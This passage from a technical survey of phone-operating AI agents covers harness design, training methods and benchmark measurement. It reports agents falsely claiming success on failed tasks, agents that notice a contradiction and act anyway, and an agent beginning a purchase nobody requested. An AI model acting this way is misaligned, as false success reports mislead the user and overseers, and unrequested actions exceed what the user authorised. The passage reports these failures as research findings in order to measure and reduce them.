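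With this help, the small model OS-Atlas went from 4.3% to 27.6% on AndroidWorld. M3A, which called GPT-4o throughout, scored 28.4% but used 87,469 large-model tokens, compared with EcoAgent's 3,240. Current success rates are far higher, but the token saving comes from EcoAgent's design and should carry over to better models.

Newer models can also do much of this work alone. In Alibaba's MobileWorld, a benchmark of 161 phone tasks, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro scored 62.7% as a single model, higher than the best multi-part framework. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gives 82.1% for a later single model. The MobileWorld team found that scores rose by 15.5 points from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 and by 9.3 points from Kimi K2.5 to K2.6. In both cases, the largest source of improvement was getting out of loops, which Minitap had needed a special review of past steps to do.

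A good starting point today is one strong model in a loop, with code that checks typed text and repeated actions. A separate planner is worth adding if the agent loses track of long tasks.

### What to carry from step to step

Past screenshots show the model what its actions did, but each one the harness resends makes the prompt longer. Xie and colleagues tested different amounts of history on 390 recorded tasks in 44 Chinese apps. "Every step right" is the share of tasks in which each of the model's actions matched an acceptable recorded action.

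| History sent to the model | Every step right | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No past screenshots | 36.2% | 1,537 |
| 1 past screenshot and a summary | 72.8% | 2,239 |
| 2 past screenshots and a summary | 73.8% | 2,760 |
| 5 past screenshots and a summary | 74.1% | 3,642 |
| 1 past screenshot, no summary | 56.4% | 2,171 |
| 5 past screenshots, no summary | 73.0% | 3,507 |

Adding one past screenshot doubled the score, while adding four more raised it by only 1.3 points. The summary added 16.4 points with one past screenshot, using only 68 tokens, but 1.1 points with five, so it mostly replaces the information in the older screenshots.

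One past screenshot isn't the best setting for every model. Xie and colleagues had trained theirs to write these summaries, and the recorded tasks averaged only 6.6 steps. *HiconAgent* (2026) keeps the last two screenshots with their actions. When the MobileWorld team ran several leading models on its benchmark, the number of past screenshots strongly affected performance, in ways that differed between models. A developer who changes models should test this setting again.

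For tasks that involve several apps, the agent also has to remember exact facts, such as a train time from an email that it needs to set an alarm. Minitap gives its agents a scratchpad where they can save a note under a name and read it at any later step. EcoAgent instead turns each screenshot, which would take more than 1,400 tokens, into a description of 50 to 150 tokens. These descriptions are enough to follow the agent's progress, but names, prices and codes are safer copied character for character into separate notes.

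### Predicting the next screen

An agent normally learns what a button does by tapping it. A world model predicts what an action would do, so the agent can compare several actions before taking one. In the alarm run, a good world model would have predicted that tapping the + button opens a search page for adding a city, and the agent could then have tried the bell first.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?*, tested this on AndroidWorld. At each step, the agent proposed three actions and the world model predicted the screen after each one. Gemini 3 Flash then scored the three actions, and the harness carried out the one with the highest score. Each prediction was a text description of what would change, a text description of the whole new screen, or code that the harness turned into an image.

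| Agent and harness | No prediction | Text: changes only | Text: whole screen | Image from code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, M3A | 50.6% | 66.6% | 67.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4, M3A | 56.0% | 63.8% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, M3A | 40.1% | 44.6% | 39.0% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Mobile-Agent-v3.5 | 57.2% | 55.2% | 51.9% | 51.1% |

Text predictions helped Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 considerably. The AndroidWorld test didn't include a run with three proposals and a judge but no predictions, so the proposals and judge may account for some of the gain. In a separate single-step test, though, choosing among three proposals without predictions improved GPT-5.4 by less than a point.

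In Mobile-Agent-v3.5, a harness that does more reasoning and checking of its own, every kind of prediction made Qwen3-VL-8B worse. Sometimes the agent already had the right action, but a false prediction led the judge to choose another. Predicting changes as descriptions also made tasks take 3.4 times as long with Gemini 3 Flash and 4.6 times as long with GPT-5.4.

Phone agents also tend to be overconfident. Xu and colleagues measured the entropy of Qwen3-VL-8B's choices, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. It averaged 0.08 on recorded Android tasks, against 0.34 on a test of choosing software functions. The three proposals are therefore often the same action, which leaves the judge no alternative. Predicting the result of acting on each element before the agent chooses avoids this problem, and it made single steps much more accurate. But a screen in that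 test had about 35 elements, and the method used more than 30 times as many tokens as asking the agent to reconsider one action.

For most taps on a phone, trying the button and pressing Back if it was wrong takes less work than predicting what the button will do. Prediction makes more sense before an action that Back can't undo, such as deleting a conversation, but even then a wrong prediction could make the action seem safe when it isn't.

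### Deciding that the task is finished

An agent can stop too early or too late. *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese apps, defines early termination as reporting success without completing the task, and overdue termination as completing the task but continuing to act until the step limit. In the alarm run, stopping at step 7 would have left the alarm unsaved, and continuing after step 9 could have created a second alarm or switched off the first.

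Early stopping is particularly troublesome because the user gets a report of success. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) examined 125 failed tasks from ParaGUI, a system that can run several screen-operating agents in parallel. In 111 of them (89%), the system reported success although the final state was wrong. The other 14 ended when it gave up or ran out of budget. These figures cover only failed tasks, so they don't show how often success reports were false overall.

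Agents often fail to click the last button a task requires. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of desktop agents for blind users, an agent asked to save a Word file as a PDF chose the PDF format but never clicked the final Save. Another created a new sheet in Excel and then kept adding more. Errors of stopping or repetition accounted for 17.6% of the attempts that GPT-5 only partly completed.

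A good rule is to require visible evidence for each part of the goal. The prompt in *From Interaction to Capability* (2026) requires the screen to show the outcome for the correct object and values, and states that the "disappearance of a form alone is not confirmation". For the alarm, the evidence is a saved entry that reads 6:00 PM and is switched on. If an app returns to its home page after sending a message, the agent can check for the message in the conversation. This takes an extra step or two, but it is better than sending the message again or assuming that it was sent.

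### Giving up

Some requests are impossible, often because the user has made an innocent mistake. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, built a test of such requests by altering real phone instructions. Some of the altered instructions contradict themselves, such as one to press Delete to save a file. Others don't fit the screen, such as a request to press the red button when every button is blue. The correct response is always to stop. The researchers also tested a prompt that told the model to check whether the request was possible before acting.

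| Model | Possible requests done correctly | Stopped at a contradiction | Stopped when the screen didn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 with the check | 76.2% | 50.6% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 31.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the check | 67.2% | 58.5% | 42.2% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 74.6% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B with the check | 73.8% | 2.2% | 4.0% |

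The prompt helped the general models a lot, with little or no loss of performance on possible requests, so there is a good case for including it. It hardly affected UI-Venus, which its developers had trained specifically to operate screens. Huang and colleagues found that some agents noted the conflict while reasoning and then acted anyway.

For open models, the researchers also adjusted the internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works. Their method detects a pattern typical of impossible requests and pushes the model towards stopping. Together with the prompt, it raised UI-Venus's score to 44.2% on contradictions and 66.6% on requests that didn't fit the screen, but lowered its score on possible requests to 71.4%. Developers who use a commercial model through an online service usually can't make this adjustment.

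The test evaluates one screen at a time, which makes stopping look simpler than it is. In a longer task, a missing button may be further down the page or behind another tab. The agent should search the likely places before it gives up, but it shouldn't repeat a search that has already failed. The harness can count how often the same action leads to the same screen. After two repeats, for example, it could prompt the model to try something else, and after a few more it could end the attempt. The final report should explain what blocked the task, because "no alarm page found" is more useful to the user than "failed".

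### Asking the user

"Set an alarm for 6" is possible but incomplete, because the user could mean morning or evening. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiBench*, define the gap G as whatever the user wants (U) that the instruction (I) doesn't express:

G = U \ S(I)

S(I) is the set of requirements stated in the instruction, and the backslash means "without". The benchmark has 240 tasks in 25 apps, with instructions at four levels of clarity. In one example, someone wants to order a Filet-O-Fish meal from McDonald's, with a medium Coke Zero and no ice.

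| Level | What the user asks for | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | The whole order, with the pages and buttons to use | Follow the steps |
| Standard | The whole order, without the steps | Work out the steps |
| Incomplete | A Filet-O-Fish meal | Ask about the missing choices |
| Ambiguous | A hamburger meal | Find out which meal before planning the order |

The best time to ask depends on what is missing. If the agent doesn't know which meal the user wants, it should ask at the start. It can wait to ask about the drink until the app shows which ones are available. Ice is harder because the app has a default, and most people wouldn't want to be asked about every default. An agent could accept such settings and mention them in a final summary before the user pays.

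The action space also has to let the agent ask the user a question. SecAgent can end a task with success or failure but has no action for asking a question, so it must guess or stop. With Google's mobile tool, a plain-text reply ends the task, and the harness would have to detect when that reply is a question. After the user answers, the harness should take a new screenshot, because the page may have changed or timed out.

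A model can be better than another at operating apps but worse at asking the user questions. On MobileWorld's ordinary tasks, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.3% and Qwen3.5 scored 42.7%. On tasks that required asking the user a question, Gemini 3 Pro scored 29.5% and Qwen3.5 scored 54.4%.

Agents that start tasks on their own face the same decision before the first tap. *KnowU-Bench* (2026) describes one that opened a shopping app and began a purchase nobody had requested, and another that failed to open the weather forecast its user checked every morning. Opening the forecast by mistake wastes a moment of the user's time, so an agent can reasonably do that out of habit, but it should ask before starting a purchase.

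## Choosing or training the model

A developer can use a large general model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, without further training. The alternative is a smaller model trained specifically to operate interfaces, such as GUI-Owl-1.5, the model behind Mobile-Agent-v3.5, or Ant Group's UI-Venus-1.5. *MobileWeave* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds on four benchmarks, giving every model screenshots but no element tree. Three of the benchmarks are mentioned above, and the fourth, MobileGym, has 256 test tasks in simulated versions of everyday apps.

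| Model | AndroidWorld | AndroidLab | MobileWorld | MobileGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (general) | 90.5% | 75.4% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (general) | 85.3% | 71.0% | 77.8% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (general) | 81.9% | 68.1% | 70.1% | 58.6% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B (interfaces) | 73.7% | 55.1% | 17.1% | 15.6% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (interfaces) | 69.0% | 35.5% | 38.5% | 17.2% |
| Step-GUI-4B (interfaces) | 63.9% | 47.8% | 16.2% | 9.0% |
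| Qwen3-VL-8B (small general) | 47.4% | 43.2% | 10.3% | 16.5% |

The general models are more accurate, by a wide margin on the two newer benchmarks. UI-Venus and GUI-Owl, both built on Qwen3-VL, score more than 20 points higher than Qwen3-VL-8B on AndroidWorld. But all three score about the same on MobileGym, and GUI-Owl scores lower than Qwen3-VL-8B on AndroidLab. Some of the AndroidWorld gain may therefore come from training on similar tasks. *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents* (Gu, Jiang et al., 2026) points out that some earlier teams trained and tested on the same AndroidWorld tasks, or generated training tasks without checking for overlap.

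Qwen3.8-27B beats all three interface models on every benchmark, so moving to a newer general model can help more than training an old one. Training can still make a small model as good as a large one on a narrower task. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models on live iPhone apps, and they matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on those apps.

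### Price, delay and privacy

Developers who use a commercial model pay for every step the agent takes. Minitap, for example, cost $1.07 per AndroidWorld task. Developers who run a model on their own hardware avoid this fee but pay for the machines and any training. Running their own model makes more sense for a company that uses the same few apps thousands of times a day than for a person who occasionally wants the agent to set an alarm.

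Running the model on the phone removes the need for a server. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 GB of memory before it processes any input, and one with 4 billion takes up about 2 GB. As Dong and Jiang note, an agent on the phone can work offline and keep its screenshots private, but phone chips make it slow.

*PastForward* (2026) reports step times on a Galaxy S26 Ultra, averaged over 17 tasks in four apps. Reading the prompt took 2.62 seconds, writing the reply took 5.95 seconds, and carrying out the action and getting the next screen took 2.52 seconds. At about 11 seconds a step, ten steps take nearly two minutes. In tests for *MobileExplorer* (2026), planning alone took tens of seconds per step.

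Writing the reply takes more than half the time, so a developer can save the most time by having the model write less. MobileExplorer instead uses the wait to try out parts of the interface. This is reasonable for opening menus but risky on a screen with a Buy button.

*Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025), from the GELab team at the Chinese AI company StepFun, describes a mixed design that uses a large online model without sending it screenshots. A small model on the user's own hardware reads the screen and sends a text summary to the large model, which decides what to do next. The images stay private, but a summary such as "the pharmacy order is ready to pay" still reveals a good deal to the online service.

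For most developers, a general model is the better place to start. Privacy, offline use or a very large number of runs can justify using a small model instead, but then its training matters a great deal.

### From screenshots to actions: AgentCPM-GUI

Zhang and colleagues trained AgentCPM-GUI (2025) in the usual order. They started with MiniCPM-V, a general model with 8 billion parameters, and first taught it to transcribe the text in a marked region of the screen and to give the position of a named element. After this stage, it could find a button but still had trouble choosing the type of action and writing it in the right format.

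The team then trained the model by imitation, using supervised learning on the actions recorded in whole tasks. They collected 55,000 trajectories, totaling 470,000 steps, from more than 30 Chinese apps and added public English datasets. Android in the Wild contains many near-identical recordings of the same instruction, so the team compared their screenshots and kept about 40% of them.

Half of the training material in this stage was general questions about text and images, unrelated to phones. When the team trained on phone tasks alone, the model's written reasoning became thin and repetitive during reinforcement learning. Adding the general questions made training more stable.

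In the reinforcement learning stage, the model proposed several actions for a recorded screen, and a program rewarded the correct ones. The table shows how often the model got both the type of action and its details right.

| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl, with an instruction for each step | 83.1% | 90.2% |
| AndroidControl, with only the overall goal | 69.5% | 69.2% |
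| GUI-Odyssey | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| AITZ | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| CAGUI (Chinese apps) | 91.5% | 91.3% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that imitation was already enough on the two tests where scores didn't improve, because the training data for them was large and varied. That can't be the whole explanation, since the score rose by 7 points on the version of AndroidControl that tells the model what to do at each step, but not at all on the other version. So on AndroidControl, at least, the extra training helped the model carry out instructions but not decide what to do next.

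### Why imitation falls short

People who record demonstrations usually know how to use the app. In the alarm example, somebody familiar with the clock app would never tap the + button below the list of cities, so no recording would show the city search or the tap on Back that leaves it. A model trained on those recordings can still open the city search by mistake. It then has to act on a screen unlike anything in its training, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Gu and colleagues call this error accumulation.

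Cleaning the training data can make a model worse at getting unstuck. He et al. trained a model only on successful trajectories and removed any that got stuck, so it learned how to complete tasks but had no examples of recovering. In about 95 of the 256 MobileGym tasks, it repeated an action at least three times in a row while the screen stayed the same.

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains on recorded screens, has the same gap. The model proposes a tap and gets a reward, but the next screen comes from the recording, whatever the model did. AgentCPM-GUI's third stage worked this way, and Zhang and colleagues list weak error recovery among its limitations.

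*UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's Venus Team, reports that during offline training the share of correct single steps kept rising, but the share of completed tasks peaked and then fell. Results for Step-GUI show a similar mismatch on AndroidDaily, StepFun's benchmark of popular Chinese apps. Step-GUI-8B chose 89.91% of single actions correctly, against 67.69% for UI-TARS-1.5, but completed slightly fewer whole tasks, 52.50% against 56.64%. A developer who picks a model by its single-step score may therefore get one that completes fewer tasks.

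### Learning from live attempts

In online reinforcement learning, the model operates a real or emulated phone and sees what its own actions do. At the end, a program or another model checks the outcome and gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. If the model opens the city search by mistake, it has to get back out to earn the reward.

Gu and colleagues used GRPO, the method described earlier for grounding, but scored whole attempts instead of single taps. Each attempt's score, called its advantage, is again its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three of eight attempts succeed:

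mean = 3/8 = 0.375

standard deviation = √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484

each success: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29

each failure: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77

If only one attempt had succeeded, it would have scored +2.65, so a rare success has a strong effect. The model still learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, so Gu and colleagues began with easy tasks and added harder ones later. After such a group, StepFun gives its model hints so that a second round can produce some successes.

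Every action in an attempt gets the same score, even mistakes. In the nine-step alarm run, the mistaken tap on + would have received +1.29, like the useful taps, because the run ended well. Over many attempts, these errors tend to average out because bad taps appear more often in failures. *MobileRL* (2025) also adjusts the reward for the length of the attempt, so a direct route gets a higher reward than a detour. The resulting 9-billion-parameter model completed 80.2% of AndroidWorld tasks.

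A lucky group of attempts could also change the model too much. GRPO guards against this by comparing how likely an action is under the new model and under the old one:

ratio = new probability / old probability

*OpenMobile-2* (2026) sets the limits at 0.8 and 1.28. Once an action from a successful attempt is 28% more likely than before, that attempt no longer raises the action's probability.

Gu and colleagues applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS that had been trained by imitation. The model attempted each task eight times, taking at most 20 steps per attempt. Success on AndroidWorld rose from 23.0% to 49.1%. Starting with easy tasks may have contributed little, because training without that order reached 45.1% and results varied by several points between test runs.

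Most of the training time went to operating the phone emulators, which are slow. They also sometimes crash, so the team isolated each one to keep a crash from stopping the others. Running 16 emulators at once collected attempts 6.83 times as fast as running one.

### How training changed in 2026

The Venus Team built UI-Venus-1.5 in four stages. The team first trained a model on 10 billion tokens from more than 30 interface datasets. It then used offline reinforcement learning to make three specialist models, for grounding, phones and websites. Next, it trained the phone and web specialists further on live devices. Finally, it merged all three specialists into a single model.

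The team put much of its work into the data. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored recorded trajectories from 0 to 10, and the team kept those that scored at least 7. For those that scored 4 to 6, another model rewrote the instruction to match what the recording achieved, so a failed attempt at one task became a good example of another. The team rebuilt or discarded the rest. Over several rounds, the share of high-quality samples rose from 69.7% to 89.7%.

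UI-Venus-2 followed in September, with versions of 9 and 27 billion parameters. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) replaces merging with distillation, in which the specialists act as teachers for one student model. The student writes its own reply, and the teacher for that kind of task works out how likely it would have been to write each token:

signal = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

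A positive signal makes the token more likely. Most of a reply is reasoning, but only the short action at the end affects the phone, so the training concentrates on the action. If the student was right to tap but picked the wrong place, the correction covers the whole action. If it should have scrolled instead, the correction applies only to the word "tap", because the coordinates have no meaning for a scroll.

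### Where the tasks and rewards come from

Live practice requires thousands of tasks, each with a starting state and a way to check the result. Writing them by hand is slow. A language model can write them faster, but some will be impossible and many will be similar.

He and colleagues generated their tasks from the code of MobileGym's simulated apps. They listed each app's functions and the kind of information each one needs and returns, then linked functions into small programs. One program looks up a meeting, creates a note with the meeting's name as the title and its remarks as the text, and pins the note. They ran each program directly in the app code to confirm that it worked. Each program supplied both the instruction and the check, so the two always matched.

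Qwen3.8-27B attempted 2,198 tasks through the screen, and researchers kept 1,332 successful trajectories to train two versions of Qwen3-VL by imitation.

| Benchmark | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileGym | 9.4% | 40.0% | 16.5% | 43.2% |
| AndroidWorld | 44.0% | 52.9% | 47.4% | 56.0% |
| AndroidLab | 40.3% | 54.6% | 43.2% | 64.5% |
| MobileWorld | 9.1% | 22.8% | 10.3% | 27.9% |

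The MobileGym gains are the largest partly because the training used the same apps. The other three benchmarks use entirely different apps, so gains there are better evidence of general skill. These figures also include the effect of a short extra round of training on getting unstuck.

To test whether the programs helped, the team had a language model write tasks directly from the same code. The 8B model scored 29.2% on MobileGym after training on 600 trajectories from the directly written tasks, and 38.0% after training on 600 from the programs. More than half of the improvement therefore comes from imitating a stronger model, and the rest from better tasks. About 15% of the directly written tasks repeated another task with a different object, such as asking for the remarks of a second calendar event.

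Training on linked goals helped more than training on unrelated ones. The team found 42 tasks on which a model trained on single functions succeeded only 9.2% of the time, although it could reliably do each part alone. Adding 200 trajectories with several unrelated goals raised that to 40.8%. Adding 200 in which each goal depended on an earlier one, as in the meeting note, raised it to 60.1% instead. Before this extra training, the model most often failed by finishing one part and never reaching the next. Its second most common failure was acting on the wrong object.

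The extra round of training addresses the weakness of imitation. He and colleagues let the trained model work until it got stuck, had GPT-6.1 Sol take a single step to free it, and then let the model continue. They trained on the successful attempts. The number of AndroidWorld runs with a loop fell from 12.0 to 6.7, and the success rate rose from 53.4% to 56.0%. A developer can therefore teach a model some recovery without full reinforcement learning, as long as the examples start from the model's own mistakes.

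StepFun gets its training data from the model's own attempts at tasks. A program or a person judges only whether the whole attempt succeeded, and a strong language model then writes an explanation of each step. From failed attempts, the system keeps information about how the app works but doesn't train the model to predict the actions taken. StepFun reports that this method costs between a tenth and a hundredth as much as labelling every step, and that more than 90% of the labels are correct.

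The improved model then produces better trajectories for the next round. Step-GUI-8B's score on AndroidWorld rose from 44.83% in the second round to 73.40% in the third. StepFun attributes the gain to the successful long attempts that the model had begun to produce, but it didn't train a version without them to confirm this.

Step-GUI's headline score of 80.2% on AndroidWorld is for up to three attempts per task. With one attempt, Step-GUI-8B completed 67.7%, compared with 47.6% for the Qwen3-VL-8B it started from. StepFun allows the extra attempts because emulators crash, but the model also gets to retry after its own mistakes. If failures were random, the model would have completed about 97% of tasks within three attempts, so it must fail some tasks repeatedly.

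### How far the gains carry

Gu and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning teaches general skills or only the practice tasks. They kept three kinds of test material out of training: new details in a familiar task (such as another name and phone number for a contact), new tasks in familiar apps, and new apps.

| New in the test | Apps in training | Test tasks | Gain in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
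| Details only | 17 | 234 | 21.8 points |
| Task | 14 | 54 | 15.7 points |
| App | 12 | 48 | 8.3 points |

The gain shrinks as the test tasks differ more from the training tasks. In new apps it amounts to about four more tasks out of 48, so its exact size is uncertain. Success on the practice tasks kept rising after the scores on new tasks and new apps had levelled off, which suggests that longer training on the same material wouldn't have closed the gap. PPO, another reinforcement learning method, gave the same gains on new tasks and new apps. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) also reports that the success rates of 13 agents fell by about 13 points in unfamiliar apps.

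The models trained on live iPhone apps seem to have transferred better to Android, which wasn't part of their live training. They scored nearly seven times as high there as the version trained by imitation. But a gain that large is possible only if the imitation model scored below about 15%, so it must have been very weak on Android.

A developer who knows which apps the agent will use can train for them directly. Gu and colleagues gave their model eight practice tasks in each new app and 50 more rounds of training. Training a separate model for each app raised the success rate by 10.4 percentage points, and training one model for all the new apps raised it by 6.3. Even this small amount of practice needed a reliable check for every task, which few real apps provide.

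## Measuring whether the task was done

An agent can report that it set an alarm without having saved it, so a test has to judge the result independently of the agent's report. An offline test shows the model recorded screens and compares its action on each one with what a person did there. A live test lets the agent operate a phone, then checks the phone to see whether the task was done.

### Matching a recording

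Suppose a person recorded the 6:00 PM alarm by tapping Add, 6, PM and Save, and the agent prefers to choose PM before the hour. An offline test would go like this:

| Step | Screen in the recording | Person's action | Agent's action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List of alarms | Add | Add | Match |
| 2 | New alarm at 12:00 AM | 6 | PM | Mismatch |
| 3 | New alarm at 6:00 AM | PM | PM | Match |
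| 4 | New alarm at 6:00 PM | Save | Save | Match |

The agent gets three of four steps right, so it fails the task if the test requires every step to match. On a live phone, it would have tapped Add, PM, 6 and Save, and set the alarm correctly.

According to *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), step matching misleads partly because of such alternative routes and partly because a recording gives the agent no chance to correct its own mistakes. Offline tests can also be too generous, because the next recorded screen puts the agent back on course after a wrong tap.

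A test author can accept several actions for each screen, as Xie and colleagues did for their Chinese apps, but has to think of them beforehand. Offline tests do take few resources to run, and they cover far more software than live tests. The recordings in AndroidControl come from 833 apps, while AndroidWorld, a live test, has 20. An offline score is useful for checking whether a model recognises buttons in many kinds of app, but it is weak evidence that the model can finish a task.

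### AndroidWorld: checking the phone

AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, each with a verifier, a program that inspects the phone's state after an attempt to check whether the task was done. Most verifiers use ADB to read files, settings or an app's database. Where that is impractical, they check for elements on the screen.

| Task | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|
| Send a given text to a given number | The message is in the phone's message database |
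| Create a drawing with a given name | The file exists in the Pictures folder |
| Set a timer without starting it | The screen shows the right time |
| Turn on Wi-Fi and open an app | Half a point for each part |

Every attempt starts on an emulated Pixel 6 with Android 13, fixed app versions and the clock set to 15 October 2023. But a random seed determines the names, dates and messages in the task, so an agent can't pass by memorising one calendar entry.

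A verifier checks only what its author thought of. If it looks for a message to Jane, it may pass an agent that also sent the message to John. It can also reject correct work. Midscene's *MobileWorld Benchmark Report* (2026) gives an example from MobileWorld, a later benchmark, in a task involving a filter that expires in five days. The verifier required a full 120 hours, although a filter that expires on the right date can fall a few hours short. Midscene, which makes automation software, relaxed the rule for its own test, but its agent failed the task anyway, so the change didn't raise its score.

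The best agent in the original AndroidWorld test, M3A with GPT-4 Turbo, completed 30.6% of the tasks in 2024, compared with 80.0% for people. A system called AGI-0 reached 97.4% in 2025, and Favreau and colleagues reached 100% with Minitap in February 2026.

AndroidWorld tests only part of what people do on a phone, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent can do the rest. Its apps are open-source programs and Android's own tools, none of them requires a login, and fewer than one task in ten involves more than one app. The leading systems also score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can barely distinguish them.

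### MobileWorld: longer tasks

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileWorld*, built a harder test of 201 tasks in 20 apps, and 62.2% of the tasks involve more than one app. Their GPT-5 agent took an average of 27.8 steps per task, compared with 14.3 on AndroidWorld. In 45 tasks, the instruction leaves out something the agent has to ask for, such as someone's email address, and a language model plays the user who answers. Another 40 tasks require outside tools as well as the screen. The agent calls these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to other software. The remaining 116 tasks need only the screen.

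Testers usually can't look inside the database of a commercial app such as Slack, so they often rely on another model to judge tasks in such apps, and that model makes mistakes too. Kong and colleagues instead installed open-source substitutes on their own servers, with Mattermost in place of Slack and Mastodon in place of X. Their verifiers query an app's database in 95 tasks and inspect files on the phone in 74. In the rest, they compare a written answer with the correct one or use a record kept by a modified app. The substitutes make the checks reliable, but they may lack some of the clutter and odd behaviour of the commercial apps.

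In the first results, GPT-5 completed 51.7% of all tasks with the help of a separate grounding model. The best single model, Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS, completed 20.9%. Part of that gap comes from the MCP tasks, which Doubao had no way to attempt. On screen-only tasks, it scored 26.3% and GPT-5 scored 54.0%. (GPT-5's category scores average out to about 55%, not 51.7%. They probably leave out some attempts, since its MCP score of 51.6% isn't possible with 40 tasks.)

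General models soon became able to locate tap targets themselves, and the MobileWorld team tested several without a grounding model. *Trace2World* (2026), a paper on training phone agents, lists scores for newer models. All the figures below are for screen-only tasks with a limit of 50 steps.

| Model | Tasks completed | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.8% | MobileWorld |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.6% | MobileWorld |
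| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.3% | MobileWorld |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 63.2% | MobileWorld |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.5% | *Trace2World* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | *Trace2World* |
| Kimi K3 | 74.4% | *Trace2World* |
| UI-Venus-2-27B | 76.1% | *Trace2World* |
| Qwen-UI-Agent-27B | 82.1% | *Trace2World* |

Seed 2.0 Pro's overall score of 62.7%, mentioned earlier, covers 161 tasks because it includes the ones that require a question to the user.

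OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have published phone-use scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The newest general model from these companies with a MobileWorld score is GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 76.9% in the comparison by He and colleagues. Android Developers' *Android Bench 2.0* lists GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but it tests how well models write Android apps, not how well they use them.

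### What a score depends on

A success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of completing a task each time, independently of earlier attempts. With three attempts, there are two very different ways to count:

at least one success (pass@3): 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%

three successes (pass^3): 0.7³ = 34.3%

Pass@3 makes sense for code, because a programmer can run three versions and keep the one that works. On a phone, the first attempt may already have sent the wrong message, so *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting single-attempt success.

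They also saved the actions from Gemini 3 Pro's successful attempts at 96 MobileWorld tasks and replayed them without looking at the screen, much like the coordinate script for the alarm. The replay completed 41.5% of the tasks, compared with 32.7% for the model itself. Each task always starts from the same state, so if the model succeeds once in several attempts, the recording will usually succeed every time. The replay's expected score is therefore the model's pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

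The replay's score fell to 6.9% on DigiWorld, the team's own benchmark, where the app's data, colours and opening screen vary between attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the model it copied, scored 45.7% there. A test with fixed starting states can't rule out memorisation, although the experiment doesn't show that any published agent has memorised MobileWorld. AndroidWorld's random details give it some protection.

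An agent's score can depend as much on its step budget as on its model. AndroidWorld's official limit is usually twice the number of steps a person needs, so a simple task gets about ten. *Coati* (2026), which describes a phone agent of the same name, reports that rival agents' released settings allow up to roughly 120 steps. When the researchers held every agent to the official limits, most of the rivals' failures came from running out of steps rather than from wrong decisions.

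Comparing an agent's average step count with the step limit can show whether the limit is tight. In *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026), an agent that used only the screen took an average of 18.67 steps on AndroidWorld's Chrome tasks, where the average limit was 20.67. On the calendar tasks, it took 8.43 steps, and the average limit was 17.53. A higher limit might therefore help in Chrome but would probably make little difference in the calendar.

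A fair comparison also requires agents to have the same inputs and actions. Minitap reads the element tree as well as the screenshot, so its 100% score doesn't show what an agent can do from images alone. AndroidWorld offers a function that sends a text message directly, so an agent can complete the task without finding the message box, typing into it or pressing Send.

An agent's score can change from one run to the next. Rawles and colleagues ran M3A with three random seeds and got 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. Results varied even when they repeated a task with identical details. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a study of how agents recover from failure, reports larger shifts between two AndroidWorld setups. Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use completed 61 tasks in one and 45 in the other, while Gemini 3.0 Flash improved from 48 to 57. Mobile-Agent-v3-32B scored 68.1% and 65.5%, below the 73.3% its developers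 had published. A developer choosing between agents should run them all several times in the same setup and compare the spread of scores as well as the average.

### How much could be luck

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks a person might want done, so its score has a sampling error. For an agent that completes 70% of 116 tasks, treated as independent, the usual 95% margin is:

standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 116) ≈ 0.043

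margin = 1.96 × 0.043 ≈ 0.083

The result is therefore 70%, give or take about 8 points. The margin for the difference between two such agents is √2 times as large, about 12 points, or 14 tasks.

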